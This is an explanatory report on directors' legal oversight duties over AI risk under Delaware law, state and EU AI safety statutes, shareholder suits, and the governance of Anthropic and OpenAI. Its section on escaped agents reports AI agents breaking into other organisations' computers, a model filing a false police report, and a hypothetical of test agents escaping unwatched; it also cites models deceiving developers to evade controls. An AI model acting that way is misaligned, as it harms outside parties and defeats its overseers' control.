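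The reports in that case described serious misconduct by particular people, whereas Boeing's directors had mostly seen statistics and summaries of risk, along with what managers were doing about them. Concealment also mattered, because someone who hides a problem plainly knows about it. In a comparable AI case, a chief executive would learn that the company's hiring software was illegally rejecting older applicants, hide the findings from the board and keep selling the software to protect his bonus.

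The other surviving claim concerned Teligent, a drug maker that went bankrupt. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery allowed claims against two former directors and two officers to proceed. According to the law firm Sidley (2026), the directors allegedly failed to set up adequate reporting and compliance systems. The court dismissed the claim that the directors had ignored red flags, but kept some red-flag claims against the officers because of what their internal communications showed.

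Teligent's bankruptcy changed who could sue. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2025), in *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call*, describe the case as a rare direct action by a bankruptcy plan administrator, the person in charge of what remains of a failed company. An administrator can bring the company's claims without the old board's permission and can read the company's own files, while shareholders get only the records that the law lets them inspect. AI start-ups may be more exposed to this kind of suit than large companies, because many will fail and a young company is less likely to have a safety committee with years of minutes.

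Officers have reason to worry about both cases. Since a 2023 decision about McDonald's, Delaware courts have recognised that officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas, which for a head of AI safety could mean the company's AI systems. An officer is also more likely than a director to have seen an alarming test result. But shareholders generally can't bring the company's claims against officers if the directors can decide impartially whether to sue. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers for this reason, without examining what each had done.

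### What a board would need to do about AI

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) noted that no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI. Advice to boards is therefore a prediction based on cases about ice cream, aircraft and drugs.

Matera predicts that courts will apply the same standard but look for different evidence. A court will want to see that directors made a sustained effort to understand what the AI system was for, whether anyone had validated it and how problems would be reported to them.

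Taken together, the cases suggest that a board that wants to be safe from suit should do the following:

1. Identify where the company's AI could break a law that is central to its business, or injure customers.
2. Make a committee responsible for those risks and schedule regular reports on them specifically.
3. Require managers to report serious incidents quickly. Boeing's rules called for a report within 24 hours or as soon as was practicable.
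4. Ask what managers are doing about each problem, and intervene if the company is breaking the law and they are not fixing it.
5. Keep a written record of all this.

Matera adds that when a company uses AI to look for misconduct, its board cannot consciously ignore a warning that the software never produced. Directors are therefore not liable merely because an automated monitor missed something, but they may be liable if they learn that the monitor is unreliable and do nothing. Signs of unreliability could include a sudden drop in alerts, or a regulator or whistleblower reporting problems that the software had not found. If a bank's money-laundering alerts halved after a software update, for example, its directors should ask whether money laundering fell or the software was missing more of it.

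### Safety work or a paper record?

Directors can do much of this on paper. Sullivan & Cromwell, the firm that defended Boeing, concludes that records matter. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley recommend clear committee mandates, channels for reporting problems upwards and written records of follow-up, which directors can use to defeat a claim early. Judges look for signs of effort in those records but do not test whether the effort worked. Boeing's efforts did not prevent four bolts from being left out of a door plug.

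Board records do put some pressure on directors, though. Minutes that record a warning also show whether anyone responded, so a board that asks for reports has a reason to follow them up. A committee that meets every few weeks is likely to catch some problems that an inattentive board would miss. Boeing's management postponed its production targets more than once while it was reporting risks to the board, although the court record does not show that the board's questions were the reason.

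Zurn's leniency may also help safety in one respect. If every worrying report counted as evidence against the directors, lawyers would advise them to ask for fewer reports. She warned that the shareholders' theory would turn thorough reporting from a best practice "into evidence of disloyalty". Directors of an AI company can now ask for detailed test results with less fear that a long list of faults will make them liable. But managers also have a reason to describe every fault as a known issue with a plan attached, because such reports protect the board.

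The legal threat may also be weaker than directors think. Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, examined every Delaware oversight case since 1996 and concluded that the supposed revolution in directors' duties is "more rhetoric than reality". The doctrine has changed what boards do, but courts rarely hold anyone liable under it. If Shiman is right, some of the care boards now take depends on directors overestimating their legal risk, and it could fade as they read decisions like Zurn's.

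The legal pressure is strongest on a board that does nothing. A company that sells AI for hospitals and has never reported patient injuries to its directors has a good reason to start. Once the directors receive reports, they have much less legal reason to insist on improvement. Suppose a committee hears every quarter that the dosing assistant breaks a safety rule in 3% of cases, that engineers are retraining it and that the rate has not changed. After two years, the directors would be in much the same position as Boeing's were over the stamping, and a court would probably dismiss a suit against them.

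## Do AI safety laws give boards something they must watch?

A board that decides how much to spend on AI safety is usually weighing a business risk, and Delaware judges leave that to directors. That changes once a law requires a particular test or report. Directors who know the company is skipping it can't defend the omission as a commercial choice, and the exculpation clause doesn't protect them if they let it continue.

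Most companies that use AI face few requirements of this kind. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), other areas of law give directors a baseline. For example, listed companies must have an independent audit committee with a written charter, and a board that follows such rules can reasonably expect that no judge will find that it utterly failed at oversight. The firm's lawyers see no equivalent for AI. But California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the companies that build the most powerful models, according to the think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

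### California turns a company's promises into law

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

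The legislature left most of the framework's content to the developer. The framework must cover topics such as how the company decides whether to release a model and how it manages risks from using its own models internally, but the law sets no required level of safety. The developer must still comply with whatever it has published. If a company promises to have outsiders test every new model and then skips the test, it has broken state law. For these developers, the law therefore partly achieves Claire Hill's proposal to extend oversight duties to a company's own safety policies.

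SB 53 also requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Shareholders can't enforce the law, but they can cite a violation in an oversight claim.

The most useful provision for such a claim concerns whistleblowers. A large developer must let its safety staff report dangers anonymously, and must share their reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Plaintiffs usually struggle to show that a warning reached the board, but here the board's papers should either contain the warnings or be missing reports that the law required. The provision covers only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents,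 though. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

A warning can also come from outside the company. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 as a result. Whether or not the group is right, a director could easily check an accusation that specific, and would find it harder to justify never asking about it than ignoring a general worry about AI.

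### New York's law and the chatbot rules

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and follow it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Penalties are again at most $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will enforce the act and can write further rules under it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

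Those rules may matter more to directors than the penalties, because a regulator can turn a loose promise about monitoring into a deadline, and a missed deadline is much easier to prove than a breach of the promise. Until a regulator does that, a board could be shown to have ignored much the same things in New York as in California, mainly a known departure from the company's own framework.

Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, apply to smaller companies too. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know are minors to take regular breaks. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has had a similar law since November 2025.

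A shareholder could use these laws even without a catastrophe. Suppose an operator's logs show that its protocol failed for hundreds of suicidal users. If the directors saw this and did nothing, they would have ignored a red flag. If nobody had arranged for them to hear about it, they would look more like Blue Bell's board.

### Europe's larger fines

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also binds American companies that offer their models in Europe. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they built them. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risk must also test them, reduce the dangers they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion,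 the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. A plaintiff could show that a board ignored an overdue risk test or an unanswered request from the Commission's AI Office.

Under the same act, companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants, must follow the developer's instructions, put competent people in charge of overseeing the system and monitor how it performs. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission moved in late 2025 to postpone them. Once they apply, evidence could show that an employer's directors knew nobody was overseeing the screening software.

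The EU's revised product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product. They apply to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, and each member state has to write them into its own law. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence. The manufacturer also stays responsible for faults that it could fix through updates after release.

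These rules probably add less to directors' duties than the AI Act does. A company that sells a defective product has to pay compensation, but the sale does not itself break a prohibition, so a Delaware judge might still see the decision to sell as a business risk. The rules mainly increase the company's loss when something goes wrong. They also give a board a reason to ask about faults customers report after launch, because a company that could have sent out a fix and didn't will find it harder to defend itself.

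### What the escaped agents broke

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had taken unintended actions on other organisations' computers. The most serious incident was the July attack on Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In a later case, an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

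California's new safety law did not require the July attack to be reported, because state officials said it fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). An incident counts only if somebody is hurt, a catastrophic risk materialises, or a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in at a software company may meet none of these conditions.

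The duty to follow a published framework has no such threshold, and the framework must cover the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. A developer that promised to monitor its tests and didn't could be in breach even if nobody was hurt.

On November 16 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, but the first page of the complaint cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under constant oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the attack. He also wrote in a newsletter that the company "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The phrase has a stricter meaning in a Delaware court, where a shareholder would have to show that the directors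 themselves saw the signs. An allegation that staff missed them points to carelessness.

### The suit to stop frontier development

Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

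Their main legal ground is California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs sue over unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- letting AI build ever better versions of itself
- trying to create AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
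- releasing AI that breaks into other people's computers
- releasing AI that its developer may be unable to contain

The groups also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. The hacking allegation looks the strongest, because laws against breaking into computers already exist. The request to ban whole lines of research is much more ambitious. Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which may be hard for advocacy groups.

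The groups did not sue any directors, but their complaint would be useful to a shareholder's lawyer because it collects the executives' own warnings in one place. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, Anthropic warned in its latest filing for a stock-market listing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements show that a company took the danger seriously, but like the newspaper column in the Citigroup case, they are not a warning to a board that its own company is breaking a law.

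### If it happened twice

Suppose a listed AI developer has promised in its SB 53 framework that staff will watch every test of a model with strong hacking skills, day and night. In March, AI agents escape from a test and break into a supplier's computers. Managers tell the board, and the attorney general sends a subpoena. In November, agents escape again, on a weekend when nobody is watching, and shut down a payroll company for four days. The developer loses $300 million in cancelled contracts, settlements and legal costs. A shareholder inspects the board's papers and brings a derivative suit.

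The shareholder must first identify a law that the company broke. The hacking itself is a weak basis, because anti-hacking laws generally punish intentional access, and nobody at the company intended it. Leaving the system unmonitored over the weekend is a stronger basis, because it breached the company's framework and therefore SB 53. If the framework had promised only "appropriate monitoring", the company could argue that it had complied.

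The March escape is similar enough to the November one to count as a red flag, or warning, to the directors. The subpoena is weaker evidence than it seems unless the complaint shows that the directors knew what it was about. The best evidence would be a whistleblower report, included in the directors' June papers, that staff had left tests unwatched on five of the last 13 weekends.

The outcome would depend largely on what happened after June. If managers hired more staff and told the board in September that the gaps had fallen to one weekend, the case would resemble Boeing's and would probably fail. OpenAI could point to a similar response after the real incidents, because it said it had paused training its most capable models until they had additional safeguards (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). If instead the minutes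 showed that the directors discussed the gaps but kept the testing schedule because a rival was ahead, a judge could infer that they knowingly let the company break the law.

The shareholder must also show that the breach caused the loss. A $1 million penalty would hardly justify the suit, but the $300 million counts if the lack of monitoring over the weekend caused it. The developer would reply that the agents moved too fast for anyone to stop, but that argument is weaker for an attack that lasted four days.

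Finally, the shareholder must meet the demand requirement. If the board has nine directors and three joined after June, the shareholder needs to show that five of the other six face a substantial likelihood of liability. A report that went only to a three-member safety committee would not be enough. SB 53 makes it more likely that the whole board saw the warning, because it requires companies to share whistleblower reports with directors.

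### Weak laws and laws that may not last

The size of a law's penalties matters less in an oversight claim than it does to a regulator. Blue Bell's shareholders sued over an outbreak and the costly rescue that followed, not over the size of any fine for breaking food-safety rules. This weakens the objection that laws like SB 53 give directors little to answer for, though the largest penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and the law did not require a report of the most alarming incident of its first year.

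Repeal is a more serious problem because it removes the legal duties that directors could be faulted for ignoring. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with one based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

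The federal government has also tried to override state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that federal rules displace laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Neither is a statute. The bill furthest along, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers over risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which is most of what SB 53 covers. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, now wants more protective state laws to survive, and Democrats will control the House from January.

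Directors' legal risk depends more on whether a specific rule exists than on whether a state or Congress wrote it. A federal duty to report incidents would create the same risk as a Californian one. If Congress blocked the state laws and put nothing in their place, directors would still be subject to general laws, which the bill would preserve. Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on such laws, and so does the one that the Florida Attorney General filed in June under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. But directors rarely know in advance that their company is breaking a ban on "unfair" conduct, and without that knowledge it is hard to accuse them of bad faith.

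A weakness of SB 53 is that it holds developers to their own promises, which gives a board that cares only about liability a reason to promise less. The law makes this somewhat harder by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change.

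## Do directors owe anything to people whom an AI system may harm?

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe no duty to the people its AI systems harm. Those people's injuries affect directors' duties only when the company loses money or breaks the law. One shareholder sued to widen directors' duties and lost. Some AI developers have chosen a type of company whose directors must weigh outsiders' interests, but outsiders can't enforce that duty.

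### A shareholder who owned other companies too

James McRitchie, a shareholder advocate, sued the directors of Meta with the support of a nonprofit, The Shareholder Commons, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024). He alleged that they had made Meta richer by damaging the rest of the economy, and that this hurt Meta's shareholders, who also owned shares in many other companies.

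The Delaware judge Travis Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, sets out the argument, which had four steps:

1. Directors owe duties to the company's stockholders.
2. Stockholders are investors, and prudent investors spread their money. Institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares.
3. A diversified investor's returns follow the economy as a whole more than any one company.
4. Directors must therefore run the company in the way that is best for the economy.

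McRitchie relied on press reports about leaked documents. Meta's own research had found that heavier use of Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. Staff had written that a change to Facebook's algorithm made it "an angrier place". The board pointed to $5 billion in safety spending, but Meta had spent $44 billion buying back shares in 2021 alone.

Suppose an index fund owns 5% of every listed company, including an AI developer. The developer can earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model that also makes fraud easier, and the fraud will cost the other companies $4 billion. The fund would gain $50 million and lose $200 million, so it is better off if the developer holds the model back. McRitchie's theory would oblige the developer's directors to consider the fund's $200 million loss. Under existing law they need only consider the developer's $1 billion gain,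 minus whatever the fraud costs the developer itself in lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

Laster dismissed the suit in April 2024, mainly because Delaware Supreme Court decisions had always assumed that directors serve the shareholders of one particular company, as American courts had since the early nineteenth century. A lower court could not change that, even if the change was a good idea. Laster thought McRitchie had shown only that some academics assumed a different rule and that some investor groups would prefer it. Meta had accused McRitchie of using the case "to broadcast his theories about how he would like the law to change", according to Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*.

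Laster also doubted that McRitchie's rule was good policy. He noted that governments can use regulation or taxes to deal with externalities, which are costs, such as pollution, that a business imposes on others. The rule would have put much of that job on judges. Most directors own a lot of their company's stock, so the rule would have treated them as having a conflict of interest, and they would have had to prove in court that their decisions had not harmed the economy as a whole.

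The ruling does not stop directors from considering outsiders' interests. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) criticizes the ruling's broad wording for casting doubt on the settled point that they may. In practice, a board that holds back a model to protect the public can usually argue that a scandal would damage the company, and the business judgment rule protects that choice.

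### Harms that never come back to the company

A board that looks only at the company's interests will value a precaution at roughly p × min(r × H, A), where p is the chance of the harm, H is its total cost to everyone, r is the fraction of that cost that returns to the company, and A is what the company is worth. For AI harms, this can be much less than the true expected cost, p × H, because little of the cost may return to the company and the total may far exceed what the company is worth.

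First, a harm may be spread thinly. If a chatbot gives slightly bad financial advice to 50 million people and each loses $20, the total is $1 billion, but few of them will notice and fewer will sue. In that case r is close to zero, and the directors have little financial reason to fix the advice.

The second is that a harm may exceed the company's assets. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is at most $500 million, because they can't lose more than their shares. A $1 billion precaution that removed the risk would be well worth it for society, but it would cost shareholders more than it saved them. The directors could still buy it, but their duty to the company wouldn't press them to.

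Insurance could correct part of this if the law required developers to insure against the full harm, since a riskier company would pay a higher premium. But a catastrophe may be too large for insurers to cover, as Anthropic has warned, and premiums would then not reflect that risk.

Growth helps to some extent. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, so its shareholders have far more to lose than a start-up's. Even a loss of that size would be small compared with some of the risks that AI developers describe. Anthropic's own filing mentions "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, and the threat of a lawsuit does not deter directors from risking an event that might leave nobody alive to sue.

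### What a public benefit corporation changes

Laster pointed out that a company's founders can write different duties into its charter. Since 2013, Delaware has also offered a ready-made version, a for-profit company called a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter.

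Anthropic and OpenAI both chose this form. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17 for its stock-market listing, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity is better off in the long run. Its shares began trading on November 19 at well above the $83 offer price, and the company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

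In the fraud example, directors of a public benefit corporation would have to weigh the $4 billion, but they could still release the model. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law treats a director as having met the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is about as lenient as the business judgment rule.

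Under the same section, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because the company's conduct affects them, so the victims of the fraud could not sue over how the directors balanced competing interests. The section also rules out McRitchie's argument about conflicts, because owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director conflicted. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director who has no conflict but fails to balance those interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. An ordinary exculpation clause therefore covers the failure, and a shareholder who won would probably get a court order but no damages.

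Only shareholders can bring such a suit. Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, stock worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made the duty much easier to enforce. Before it, plaintiffs would have needed a stake worth close to $30 billion at the offer price. Now they need about 24,000 shares, a small holding for a pension fund.

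But a fund with that many shares has no obvious reason to sue for more caution. If it won, Anthropic would earn less and the fund's shares would probably fall, while most of the benefit would go to strangers. A fund that owned the whole market, like the one in McRitchie's theory, might gain overall. Shareholders who think the board has given too little weight to profit can also sue.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

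Because lawsuits are a weak check on how directors balance competing interests, it matters who appoints the directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share with no financial value, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's board. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

Four of the five trustee seats are filled, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank.

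*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic said it expected them to focus on long-range questions, such as whether its leaders had good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first. The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain major actions, which, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

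The seven co-founders control most other votes. Their jointly owned company holds one share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and elects the directors whom the trust does not. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold shares without votes. The public can never have more than 49.9% of the vote, and the filing warns that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

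It is less clear that the trust could prevail against the founders. Under the trust's original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued, when the trust agreement was still secret, that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic published the agreement with its October filing, from which Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees hold a special class of stock for such votes and lose it if they go to work for a rival, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

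The trust has also been slow to use its power. In early October it was entitled to four of the seven board seats but had filled only three, according to loops. The remaining seat had been empty since May. The trust's appointees therefore made up half of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI's structure gives outsiders somewhat more protection than Anthropic's, because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company (Fortune, 2026). The Foundation's own directors owe their duties to its charitable mission, and state attorneys general can enforce those duties. Anthropic's trust is a private one, and no public official has a comparable role in supervising it.

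OpenAI accepted conditions from the attorneys general of Delaware and California so that they would not oppose its October 2025 restructuring. The most important condition for safety requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security matters. The conditions also kept the safety committee under the Foundation and gave the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, the right to observe the company's board meetings.

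In the fraud example, OpenAI's directors could not count the $1 billion, while Anthropic's would have to give it some weight. On paper, OpenAI's directors have the strongest duty towards the public of any major developer's directors. But that duty depends on what counts as a safety matter, and a board might treat a model that helps fraudsters as either a safety problem or an ordinary product flaw to be fixed after release.

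The people in charge may matter more than the wording of directors' duties. Fortune reported in June 2026 that nearly every OpenAI Foundation director also sat on the company's board, so they would often be supervising themselves. California's attorney general relied first on general laws when he sued OpenAI in November, although he had obtained safety promises from the company a year earlier.

### A delay that nobody could have ordered

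On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the filing as ruling out any slowdown that the rest of the industry did not share.

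Directors of any Delaware company could have approved such a delay, and the business judgment rule would have protected them. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors could be more candid about the reason, justifying the delay as good for the public without having to show that it would eventually be profitable. A shareholder who sued over it would have had to prove that no sensible person would have agreed to it, and could not have voted the founders out.

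Few people, if any, could have compelled the delay. The trustees had no authority over the training schedule and could at most have chosen directors who favoured a delay. A shareholder with $2 million of stock would have had to show that going ahead on time was irrational or that the directors were conflicted or uninformed. People whom the model might harm had no claim. California could have acted only if the company was breaking a law, such as SB 53, which requires the company to follow its published framework.

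None of them could stop Anthropic from changing its mind and starting the training the next day, either. The same legal protections would cover a decision to start the training earlier.

### Do these structures bind anyone?

The best argument for the public benefit form is that it lets directors make decisions that an ordinary board can't easily make. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the platform, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above the company's estimated value. A public benefit corporation's directors can consider who the buyer is. An AI developer's directors could therefore refuse to sell its models to a company with worse safeguards, which would probably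 do more to protect people than any suit over a single release.

A company's legal form may also influence who becomes a director. A director chosen by disinterested trustees has less reason to please the founders, and a legal duty to weigh the public's interests gives that director a respectable argument in the boardroom. This influence could be large, though the law can't measure it.

However, the duty leaves the company to decide what benefits the public. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses its own progress under five headings that it chose, with closing comments from the trust. Anthropic's purpose also includes developing advanced AI, so a board that wants to move faster can argue that humanity is better off if a careful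 developer stays ahead. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not get AI to improve itself. Directors who believe that could approve almost any training schedule in good conscience.

Some critics think that boards meant to protect a company's mission have too much freedom. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, warn about boards that have power over a company without answering to its investors. As Fortune describes the paper, such boards can hurt investors and undermine the mission. Fried told Fortune that OpenAI's current directors are no more constrained than those of 2023.

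In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody doubted its legal power to do so. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.

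## What have shareholders sued over so far?

The first shareholder suits accusing directors of letting a company break the law with AI are about training data, not about people hurt by a released AI system. Investors have also brought dozens of class actions claiming that companies exaggerated what their AI could do or hid its problems.

### Four suits over training data

Between April and November 2026, shareholders brought derivative suits against the leaders of Adobe, Microsoft, Apple and Alphabet, Google's parent company. They allege that directors and officers let the companies train AI on material the companies had no right to use. An earlier derivative suit at Apple, in June 2025, was over delays to Siri's AI features, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Investor Sues Cook, Others, Over Siri AI Upgrade Delay* (2025).

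| Company | Federal court and date | Defendants | Alleged conduct | Main losses claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Northern California, April 24 | 14 directors and officers, including former chief executive Shantanu Narayen | Trained SlimLM, a small language model for working with documents, on a dataset containing pirated books | Possible copyright damages, $2.5 billion of share buybacks, about $150 million paid to Narayen |
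| Microsoft | Western Washington, June 30 | 14, including chief executive Satya Nadella | Trained AI on copyrighted works, alone and with OpenAI, and hid problems with its Copilot assistant | Possible copyright damages, threatened software revenue, executives' pay |
| Apple | Northern California, August 14 | 14, including Tim Cook, then chief executive | Trained models on pirated books and YouTube videos, and took voiceprints without consent | Possible damages, $45 billion of buybacks, about $212 million paid to Cook |
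| Alphabet | Northern California, November 11 | 13, including chief executive Sundar Pichai and founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Trained models on pirated datasets, and took voiceprints without consent | Costs of copyright and privacy suits, $169.6 billion of buybacks |

Wissbroecker and Notis (2026), lawyers for a union pension fund, set out the case against Adobe in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*. Swope, Bottini and Arnzen (2026) set out the case against Microsoft in *Shareholder Derivative Complaint*, and Bottini and Wissbroecker (2026) set out the case against Apple in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*. The allegations against Alphabet come from Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), and those about buybacks come from Rijo's *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (2026).

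The voice claims rely on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to give written notice and get written consent before it collects a voiceprint, a set of measurements that identifies a speaker. The shareholder in the Apple and Alphabet cases says both companies extracted voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech without doing either.

All four shareholders also claim that directors misled investors in proxy statements, the documents a company sends out before a shareholder vote. These claims fall under federal securities law and require only negligence, a lower standard than for oversight claims. But the misleading statement must have caused the loss through the vote. Re-electing directors seldom causes a company a direct loss, so courts often dismiss these claims.

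Judges do not appear to have ruled on any of the four suits. Adobe's was before the federal judge William Orrick in May (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States*, 2026), and other Adobe investors brought a similar suit in June (Price, *Adobe Faces Derivative Claims For AI Copyright Infringement*, 2026). Microsoft's shareholder has told the court that his case is related to a securities class action from the same month (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Copyright shareholder derivative suit plaintiff Anderson files notice to relate case*, 2026). The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World counted Apple's suit as the fifth of its kind, a count that includes one against the leaders of the chipmaker Nvidia (*Before retiring, Tim Cook sued in copyright shareholder derivative lawsuit*, 2026).

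### How strong are they?

The number of suits is a poor measure of how widespread shareholders' concern is, because several of them involve the same lawyers or the same plaintiff. Wissbroecker worked on the Adobe and Apple cases while at different law firms, and Bottini's firm worked on the Microsoft and Apple cases. Phil Rosen is the plaintiff in both the Apple and Alphabet cases.

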